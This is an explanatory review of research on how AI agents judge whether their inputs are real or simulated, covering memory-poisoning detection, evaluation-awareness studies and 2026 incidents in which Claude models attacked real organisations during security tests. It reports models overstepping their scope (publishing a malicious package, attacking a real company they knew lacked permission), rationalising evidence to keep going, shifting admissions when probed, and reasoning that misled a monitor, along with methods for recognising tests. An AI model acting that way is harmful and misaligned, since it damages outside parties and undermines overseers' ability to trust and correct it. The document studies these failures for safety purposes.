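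A security team might look for this in the log of an agent's actions. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows that whether it can be detected there depends on how the agent gets its notes. If the agent must look them up with a tool, the log records the lookup before the email. In the main tests of this design, all 289 successful attacks left this trace. Leong admits that this is nearly true by definition, since the agent had no other way to get the address. In other agents, the surrounding software adds relevant notes to the context automatically, and a log of the agent's tool calls doesn't record that step. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, the trace appeared in all 80 successful attacks on an agent that looked up its notes and in none of the 141 on an agent that received them automatically. Leong treats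 this comparison as suggestive because it used few distinct scenarios.

Finding the trace doesn't show that an attack happened, because an agent that looks up a colleague's address and sends an email leaves the same trace. Across 13 models, the trace appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions, so if 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of sessions with the trace would be attacks. Checking for recipients outside the organization didn't solve the problem, because that rule flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses. An earlier version of Leong's paper recommended the trace as an early filter, but Leong has withdrawn the recommendation.

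Software could also log automatic retrieval to show which notes an agent had received before it acted, but it would still need to record who supplied the content of each note. Suppose the freezer agent finds a note that the probe reads 5 °C too high, so it treats a reading of −12 °C as −17 °C and raises no alarm. The correction would be right if the agent had written the note after comparing the probe with a calibrated thermometer, but not if it had copied the claim from a stranger's email. Unless the software saved the claim's source with the note, the agent may have only the wording to judge by, and the stranger could have written it in the agent's style.

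## How well models tell real tool outputs from simulated ones

If nobody has recorded where a tool result came from, a language-model agent has to judge it by its content. Researchers have started to measure how well models do this, mainly because they want to run safety tests in simulated environments that models don't recognize as simulated. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies *audits*, in which one model, the auditor, tests another in an invented situation. The auditor writes the instructions, plays the user, and makes up the result of every tool call. If the tested model asks for a list of the files in a folder, the auditor writes one, although the folder doesn't exist.

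Ahlqvist and colleagues then showed the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. They ran up to 149 audits of each model and compared them with 40 real transcripts, half public chats and half sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Picked the real transcript: ordinary audits | Picked the real transcript: refined audits |
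|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86% | 77% |

To refine an audit, the auditor drafted each message or tool result, and a copy of the tested model criticized whatever looked artificial. The auditor then revised the draft, and the copy chose the more convincing version. For the results in the table, the auditor worked on four drafts in parallel and revised each twice. Repeated criticism helped more than extra drafts. With Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of criticism and revision raised the share of comparisons the audit won from 9% to 34%, while extra drafts without criticism made almost no difference.

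Some of this improvement came from refining the audits to put less pressure on the model, make harmful intentions less obvious, and take longer to reach the behaviour of interest. A model may recognize an ordinary audit by its requests, which real users rarely make, even if every tool result looks real. The table therefore probably overstates how well models recognize simulated tool results.

### The same task, real and simulated

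For a fairer comparison, Ahlqvist and colleagues took 50 real Claude Code sessions, gave the auditor the first message from each, and had it simulate the rest. They cut both versions before the user's second message, so only the agent's work and the results it received followed the request. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the real session an average of about 84% of the time across five combinations of auditor and wording.

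In another version, the tested model ran inside the real Claude Code software, which supplied its usual instructions and tool definitions. Opus 4.7 was right about 86% of the time. The tool results were the main fake part left, so this version comes closest to measuring whether a model can recognize fake tool results. The agent's own messages may also have provided clues, because a different model may have written the ones in the real session.

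Stronger models seem to be better at telling real tool outputs from simulated ones. When each simulated session was compared with each of the 50 real ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the real one 53% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. Sonnet 4.6 was right 69% of the time, Opus 4.7 78% and Opus 4.8 86%.

The judgments also depend on details unrelated to realism. Moving the system instructions from the end of a transcript to the beginning changed the results, especially for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7's preferences were also sometimes inconsistent. In 13 of 250 comparisons, it always preferred the session from the genuine software to the plain simulation, but the plain simulation was the only one it ever preferred to the real session. A single realism score for each transcript couldn't produce this pattern.

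An agent at work has a harder task, because it usually receives one tool result without a real one beside it. Ahlqvist and colleagues also wrote a prompt for this task, in which a model reads a coding agent's conversation and the next tool result, then scores the result from 0 (certainly written by a language model) to 1 (certainly real). The prompt includes the fact that about half the results are fake, which is information an agent at work would not have.

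### Recognizing a test

Joe Needham and colleagues tested a related ability, recognizing evaluations, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts was to come from an evaluation. The samples came from 61 datasets, including public benchmarks, real conversations and records of agents at work. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Models and people both did better on agents' transcripts than on chats.

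An AUROC is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, so these scores can be compared with the 86% to 99% that newer models achieved on ordinary audits. The newer models may be better at recognizing tests, but the audits may also have been easier to recognize than Needham and colleagues' evaluations.

Recognizing a test is different from recognizing a fabricated input. In SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks in the collection, a model has to fix real bugs from open-source projects, and an agent can run the code to see what happens. The agent may correctly conclude that this is a test, although every result it receives is genuine. A simulation also need not be a test, as the vaccine freezer shows:

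| | Real inputs | Simulated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Staff unplug an empty freezer to see how the agent reacts | An auditor makes up temperatures and grades the agent |
| Not a test | The agent guards vaccine on an ordinary night | An engineer uses a simulated freezer to plan maintenance |

An agent that decides it is in a test therefore still doesn't know whether its commands reach a compressor.

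In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) measured the two suspicions separately. They simulated a company in which AI agents used Slack to decide who would work on which project. Across 70 runs with five agents each, 26% of the agents reasoned that someone had constructed the situation, the people or the data. A further 11% noticed only that the environment was simulated. The rates differed greatly by model. Among agents using DeepSeek V4 Flash, 74% suspected a constructed situation and 4% noticed only the simulation, compared with 4% and 36% of those using GLM-5.3.

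Such suspicions are easy to overcount. A language model searched the agents' reasoning for them and flagged 3,768 sentences, but a second check found that only 38% of those treated the world as constructed. Many of the others were accurate descriptions, such as "I'm event-driven", which is how the agent's software works.

### Clocks, names and other cues

Most of the agents that noticed only the simulation did so because of its clock, which advanced with each tool call. One GLM-5.3 agent worked out that each call added about five seconds, so four minutes would take about 48 calls.

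In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) found several other cues while building a simulated moon base where language-model agents ran life support in four-hour shifts. In early trials, the agents worked out that they were in a simulation, and Habdank used their reports to identify the cues.

| What the agents noticed | What Habdank changed |
|---|---|
| Equipment readings were zero at the start | He ran the simulation for 24 hours before the agent took over |
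| Sensor clocks counted from zero | He used realistic calendar dates |
| Two readings in one shift had the same timestamp | He made each tool call advance the clock slightly |
| The crew had placeholder names | He used the names of living astronauts |
| Sensor names and reporting conventions matched BioSim, a known simulator | He hid the conventions and renamed the sensors |
| An agent could open the simulation's own files | He restricted its access |

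He also fixed errors in the simulation itself, such as crew members who briefly vanished from their compartments and units that didn't match the controls.

Removing one cue can create another. Habdank fixed the repeated timestamps by advancing the clock with each call, but the GLM agents recognized the simulated company because its clock advanced that way. To be convincing, a simulated clock would also have to advance by irregular amounts and keep running while the agent waited.

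Most of these cues also occur in real systems. A logger that takes one reading an hour will repeat its timestamp if the agent asks twice within the hour. A device may count from zero after a restart, and a clinic's database may still contain a "Test User" from installation. A cue is strong evidence only if it's much more common in simulations than in real systems, and an agent rarely knows how common it is in either. The absence of a cue is also weak evidence that a feed is real, because a careful simulation designer will have removed it.

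An agent that suspects a simulation may also misread real faults. In Taraz and colleagues' experiment, one agent attributed an odd name in a message's author field to "a quirk of this simulation", and it was in fact in a simulation. But if the freezer agent dismissed an odd reading as the scenario writer's mistake, it might fail to report a broken probe.

### What agents leave out of their reports

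After Habdank's changes, the agents seemed to believe the moon base was real. Across 672 episodes, only three of their shift reports contained the words "simulation", "simulator" or "simulated", and no agent used them to claim it was in a simulation.

For some models, he also had a record of their reasoning, which may sometimes have been a summary. He searched the part from the first six shifts, before the experiment's attack on the agents began, for the same words and "simulating". These words never appeared in the instructions or the tool results, so the agents had introduced them.

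| Model | Episodes with recorded reasoning | Share that used a simulation word |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 72 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74 | 34% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69 | 20% |
| Grok 4.6 | 140 | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33 | 3% |

Grok 4.7 used one of these words in 54 episodes, and in 52 of them it first did so in the opening shift, while surveying the base. It wrote much more reasoning than Grok 4.6, but even for the same amount of text it used the words about ten times as often. Habdank acknowledges that counting words is a crude measure. An agent may mention a simulation because it is thinking of the base's equipment as a mathematical model, or it may recognize a simulation without writing the word. The GPT-5.6 and Claude models returned no reasoning, so for them the absence of these words isn't evidence either way.

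A similar gap appears in the audits, where GPT-5.5 hardly ever voiced suspicion during ordinary runs but picked the real transcript 99% of the time when asked. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat spontaneous remarks as a lower bound on a model's awareness, and answers to a direct question as probably closer to an upper bound. Direct questions can overstate awareness because a model that can spot a simulation when asked may never consider the possibility while it works, as happened with the replaced messages in models' histories.

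A model's suspicions also need not determine its behavior. In the experiment by Taraz et al., 83% of the agents that suspected the situation was constructed made false or misleading statements to their colleagues, compared with 74% of those that showed no suspicion. Most of this small difference came from which models the agents used. The sample was big enough to rule out a large effect of suspicion, but not a modest one.

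### How good the simulators are

The auditors in these studies were general-purpose models. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) instead trained two language models specifically to simulate seven kinds of environments, including computer terminals, search engines, websites and Android phones. The training data included more than 10 million records of agents interacting with real environments.

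At each step, the simulator computes

ô[t+1] = f(c, past inputs, actions),

where c is a description of the environment, the actions include the agent's latest one, and ô[t+1] is the predicted next input. For a terminal, c might list the operating system, the installed programs and the free disk space. The simulator then writes what the screen would show after the agent's command, without running the command.

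An operator can also specify faults. In one example, the simulated computer has only 2 GB of free disk space. If the agent installs a large program, the download should finish, but unpacking should fail with a disk space error. A later command that shows disk use should report a full disk, so an agent that used it to check the error would get a consistent result.

To measure simulation accuracy, the Qwen Team recorded how real environments responded to five leading models on nine existing benchmarks. A judge with access to the real response then scored each simulated response on five aspects of quality. The team reports that its simulators did significantly better than leading general-purpose models, and that training agents in simulation brought larger gains than training them only in real environments, partly because a simulator can produce difficulties that are rare in reality.

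These results show that a simulation can be useful and relatively accurate, but not that an agent would mistake it for the real thing. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this more directly with simulated coding sessions. Even with the better of their two techniques, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked the real session more than 80% of the time. A simulator trained for the purpose might fool them more often.

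An agent could also test whether a terminal runs its commands by multiplying two large primes and having the terminal factor the product. A real computer can factor a 20-digit number almost instantly, but a simulator that only predicts text would probably get it wrong. The operator could defeat this test by passing such commands to a real computer. The test also wouldn't help with the freezer, since a short program can produce convincing temperatures.

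### True inputs that look fake

Models can make the opposite mistake and reject genuine information because it conflicts with their training. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* wasn't out yet because it was still 2022. In January 2026, WIRED reported that ChatGPT denied that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, hours after the capture.

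The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a more elaborate case in November 2025. An early version of Google's Gemini 3 denied that it was 2025, so he showed it articles and images from that year. The model called them fake and cited small details in real thumbnails as signs that AI had generated them. It accepted the date only after he turned on its search tool, although someone could have simulated the search results too.

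These anecdotes don't show how often such mistakes happen. In a related study, *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave six models more than 1,200 questions, each with a document whose answer they had altered by a small or large amount. Models that could answer correctly without the document still adopted its false answer more than 60% of the time, but they were less likely to do so when the false answer was less plausible. A true report of a surprising event may also look implausible, but the study tested resistance to false answers and doesn't measure how often models reject true ones.

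A model shouldn't treat a date as suspicious for being later than its training data, since people always use a model after its training. If a company releases a model six months after its training data ends, and people use it evenly over the following year, the average conversation takes place a year after the data ends. A model that assumes no time has passed will treat the correct date as suspicious in almost every conversation.

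### One fake in a hundred

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose that a detector classifies 90% of fake inputs and 90% of genuine ones correctly, and that one input in 100 is fake. Out of 10,000 inputs:

| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

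Of the 1,080 alarms, 990 are false, or 11 in 12. If half the inputs were fake, as in a comparison of pairs, one alarm in ten would be false. The detector is equally good in both cases, so a high score on a balanced test doesn't show how often its alarms would be right in a clinic.

Suppose one input in 100 is fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes but also flags about 10% of genuine inputs. An input it flags then has about an 8% chance of being fake. If a second detector with the same accuracy and independent errors also flagged the input, that chance would rise to 45%, but two copies of the same model would probably not have independent errors. For half of a single detector's alarms to be right, it could flag no more than about 0.9% of genuine inputs while still catching 90% of fakes.

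An agent trained mostly on simulated inputs, such as freezer exercises, would overestimate how often inputs at the clinic are fake. If it dismissed every input this detector flagged, it would reject 11 genuine inputs for every fake it caught. If it phoned the staff about each flagged input instead, it would make 12 calls for every fake it found, but it wouldn't ignore a failing freezer.

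## The 2026 incidents in which Claude models took the real internet for a simulation

In the first seven months of 2026, four Claude models reached the open internet during security tests and broke into outside organizations' systems. Two of them repeatedly described it as a simulation. The first public account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on 30 July and covered three incidents. In a longer assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew part of its first explanation.

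In each test, the model had to find a secret on a machine belonging to a fictional company. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The company's machines were simulated, but the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The instructions didn't list which systems the models could attack.

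The models were therefore right that they were in a test and that some of their inputs came from simulated sources. But the answer to "Is this a simulation?" differed between systems, so a model had to ask the question separately about each system it reached. It also had to ask whether that system's owner had agreed to take part.

| Model | What it took the outside systems to be | How it treated signs that they were unrelated to the test |
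|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Explained most of them away |
| Internal research model | Part of a sealed copy of the internet | Explained them away until it recognized a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Hardly ever asked whether the company had agreed |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Raised the possibility in 1% of its reasoning steps |

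### How one model tested the internet

The internal research model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5, made the most serious attempt to check. It was working on its task as intended when its target machine shut down, because the test ran that machine for only 24 hours. The model searched for it and ended up on the public internet. It then spent about 50,000 tokens running tests and reasoning about whether this internet was real.

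In one test, the model compared the fingerprint of a certificate authority on its list of trusted authorities with the fingerprint it remembered. The model counted the match as evidence that the internet was real. An unfamiliar authority would have been a warning sign, but the match was weak evidence because fingerprints are public.

In another test, the model repeated a request that had succeeded earlier and got an error after 0.155 seconds. It judged this far too fast for a real reply through the proxy, the intermediate server that carried its traffic. But a real reply could have arrived that quickly, so the speed was not evidence of a fake. A signal in optical fibre travels about 31,000 km in 0.155 seconds. A secure web request can take several round trips, but even with four, the server could have been nearly 3,900 km away, and large websites often have servers much closer than that to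 their users.

The model found that a well-known public storage folder was missing. The folder might be missing from an incomplete copy of the internet, but its owner could also have deleted or moved it after the model was trained. The model also treated the date, June 2026, as suspicious. It eventually suggested that the whole test was running in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA", and from then on it treated realistic details as evidence of a good replica.

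That conclusion gets the probabilities wrong. Suppose the model started out 90% sure that it was in a simulation, because its instructions said so, and that only one simulation in 1,000 would be good enough to pass its tests. Results that look real would rule out the other 999. That leaves a 10% chance of the real internet against a 0.09% chance of a nearly perfect replica, so the model should now be about 99% sure that the internet is real. The model's actual results were mixed, so they justified a smaller change than these invented figures suggest. But the apparent flaws don't fit a nearly perfect replica well either, because its builders would have had to copy the certificates correctly but forget a well-known folder.

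Anthropic had a separate instance of the same model judge each item of evidence on its own, then compared its readings with the original instance's. The separate instance read 66% of the items as signs of a real system, while the original read 31% that way. The original read another 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. Its instructions gave it a reason to think a simulation was likely in general, but they don't explain why it read so many individual items differently.

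When Anthropic replayed the deliberation from the same starting point, the model again concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation. In another experiment, the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model interpreted the evidence correctly and never attacked the real systems, but it always went on to look for other targets that might be simulated.

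### Why the model stopped

About 600 actions after deciding that it was in a replica, the model recognized the name of a real company, declared that the company was outside the exercise, and stopped attacking it. In July, Anthropic treated this as a hopeful sign because the model that stopped was the newest of the three that Anthropic had described.

Later replays suggested that the model had stopped by luck. Anthropic's researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognized the company and followed it for up to ten actions. In some replays, they also changed the evidence or wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning.

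| What the researchers changed | Replays in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| Made the company look fictitious | 0% |
| Began its reasoning with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Began its reasoning by stating that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| Began its reasoning by stating that the situation was real | 100% |

If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But Anthropic points out that the model's decisions may not be independent. If the same reasoning leads it to continue each time, it might never stop.

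The model also quit much more often when the researchers added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With this instruction, it always quit within four turns of finding that its target was down. When they restarted it from the period when it was deliberating about the internet, it quit within ten turns in 40% of replays. This suggests that the original model had a reason to prefer the simulation hypothesis, since only that hypothesis let it continue the task.

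### What Mythos 5 did with its evidence

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it was using was real. It planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public software registry, and according to Anthropic it recognized early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. But it convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the certificate authorities securing its connections, though genuine, were unfamiliar to it.

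The Claude model also took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that someone had staged the environment. An early version of Gemini 3 had made a similar mistake about 2025. When automated security scanners installed the Claude model's package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to separate instances of Mythos 5, without the preceding context, and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly said this in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It treated 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the remaining 27%.

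The separate instances were asked a direct question, whereas the original model had to raise the subject itself. This difference can't explain most of the gap, because the original model took a position on nearly three quarters of the outputs and almost always chose "simulated". However, Anthropic doesn't report how often separate instances would call a simulated system's outputs real. The 79% therefore shows that Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence differently, but not how accurately it can recognize real systems.

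The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88% of its answers. By action 250, the figure had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. The figure rose to about 40% after software condensed the model's context for the second time. The model's answers therefore seem to have depended heavily on how much of its earlier reasoning was in its context.

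### Evidence that changed its words but not its actions

Anthropic then restarted Mythos 5 from two early points and edited the tool results to make the internet look more real or more fake. When restarted just before committing to its plan, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without stronger evidence of reality and about 88% with it. Even with that evidence, it went ahead in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as without it. In one replay, it wrote that it was seeing the real registry "or a very complete simulation" and was "proceeding regardless".

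Mythos 5 did behave differently when the researchers added a one-line statement to a tool result that the host was live on the public internet, and was neither an emulated service nor a replica. In these replays it never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of them it searched for a simulated way to do so.

This line would also have been much easier to forge than hundreds of websites that respond consistently. Real servers don't normally include a statement that they aren't replicas, so a model can't rely on finding one. The model's instructions had falsely stated, just as explicitly, that it had no internet access.

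A reminder of the rules had a similarly short-lived effect. When the researchers told Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since then. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to keep going also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

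### A real company that seemed to be part of the exercise

Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It wrote that the website was real and had real users, but attacked anyway because it assumed the organizers had included the company in the test. This mistake occurred in four runs of the same test.

Anthropic inserted questions into the run it studied most closely. Opus 4.7 said that the company was real in 89% of its answers and that it was authorized to access the system in 75%. When asked what the system was, it gave average probabilities of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organizers, 27% to something built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated real company. It was therefore attacking a system that, by its own estimate, had a one in four chance of belonging to a company unconnected to the test. When the researchers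 asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that it had no permission.

Opus 4.7 had correctly identified where its inputs came from but was wrong about what it was allowed to do, so better evidence about the source would not have helped. It accessed the company's system in about 69% of unchanged replays. Adding a domain registration record that showed a long-established business left the rate at about 67%. A notice on the system that forbade access lowered it to about 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. An explicit prohibition in a message from the operator lowered it to zero.

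The early version of Opus 4.6 also didn't think it was in a simulated internet. None of its reasoning described the environment as simulated, but 87% of its reasoning steps treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. It accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

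### What the models believed

Anthropic explained the incidents differently in its two posts. In July, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. It thought the models had been misled, "arguably reasonably", by false instructions. It also noted that security exercises often contain realistic details, so looking real isn't clear evidence that a target is outside the exercise.

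In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. It now thought the models had been biased, interpreting evidence in ways that justified their actions, and reckless in pursuing the task. It still thought the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

A model might also have known that the internet was real and used the simulation as an excuse, and some of Mythos 5's answers give some reason to suspect this. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding despite that chance, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less, although it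 had learned nothing new about the target. When it had admitted some risk and was asked the same question, it retreated from the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

The researchers also used a tool that turns a model's activations into written descriptions. For 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the description indicated that the environment was real. For 4% of the model's reassuring answers to questions about harm, the descriptions suggested that the model was making excuses to continue. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and a phrase such as "building a justification" could simply describe the text the model was writing. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, and it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

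The evidence for a sincere but biased belief is strongest for the internal research model, because statements about whether the internet was real had a large effect on its actions. It also at least partly admitted the bias every time the researchers asked about it. In the published exchange, though, the researchers described the model's uneven treatment of the evidence in their question, which may have encouraged it to agree. Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. It often acted the same way whether or not it wrote that the target might be real, so its stated belief doesn't seem to have been the main reason for its actions. But it gave up its original plan when a line of text completely ruled out a simulation, which suggests that it wasn't indifferent to whether the target was real.

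Anthropic thinks the models may also be inclined to assume a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulated. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, it excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. It was right about the simulation, so those episodes would not have taught it to recognize a real website.

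Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead other models too. A monitoring model flagged only about 1% of the actions when it read the whole run, including this reasoning, but about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

### How far the experiments can be trusted

These results come from a few unusual runs. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, found only the four incidents, and studied three of them in depth. The incidents involved different models and tasks, so a comparison between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 also compares two different situations.

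The replays have their own weaknesses. Most started after the model had done a lot of work, so it may have been continuing an established pattern. The researchers' edits could look out of place, and in longer replays another Claude model made up the tool results. A model that recognized these results as artificial would have been right to call them simulated, even though the same claim was wrong in the original run. Other models also did much of the scoring, and the researchers couldn't check every score. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in individual percentages, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions similarly.

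The same problem affects tests of newer models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their lower rates are encouraging, but the tests can't show what these models would do on the real internet.

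### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran 122 tests of seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately provided internet access so that the agents could download tools, so a mistaken claim that there was no internet does not seem to explain what happened. However, errors in some of the instructions made the task look impossible to solve as intended. AISI wrote that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that its analysis presented a "mixed picture".

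TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* describes a later AISI analysis in which Mythos 5 often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated. The model attacked just as often when the researchers stated explicitly that a real person was involved. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, one explicit line ended the original plan. One possible reason is that Anthropic's line ruled out a replica, whereas a model can dismiss a "real person" as part of the script. The tasks also differed, so the wording may not explain the different results.

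AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Anthropic's later Siren tests, in which it deliberately left weaknesses in a closed environment, didn't settle the question. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that four newer models misused what they found outside it in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. But in 43% to 67% of scenarios, the newer models also mentioned that they might be in a test, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. A model that suspects a test may become more careful because someone could be watching, or less careful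 because nothing seems to be at stake.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. Two other METR publications from the autumn of 2026 don't contain its findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's August report. METR's November report is about how AI speeds up Anthropic's research and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is separate from the investigation. The detailed evidence about what these four models believed therefore still comes from Anthropic, which made them, although it has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can analyse it.
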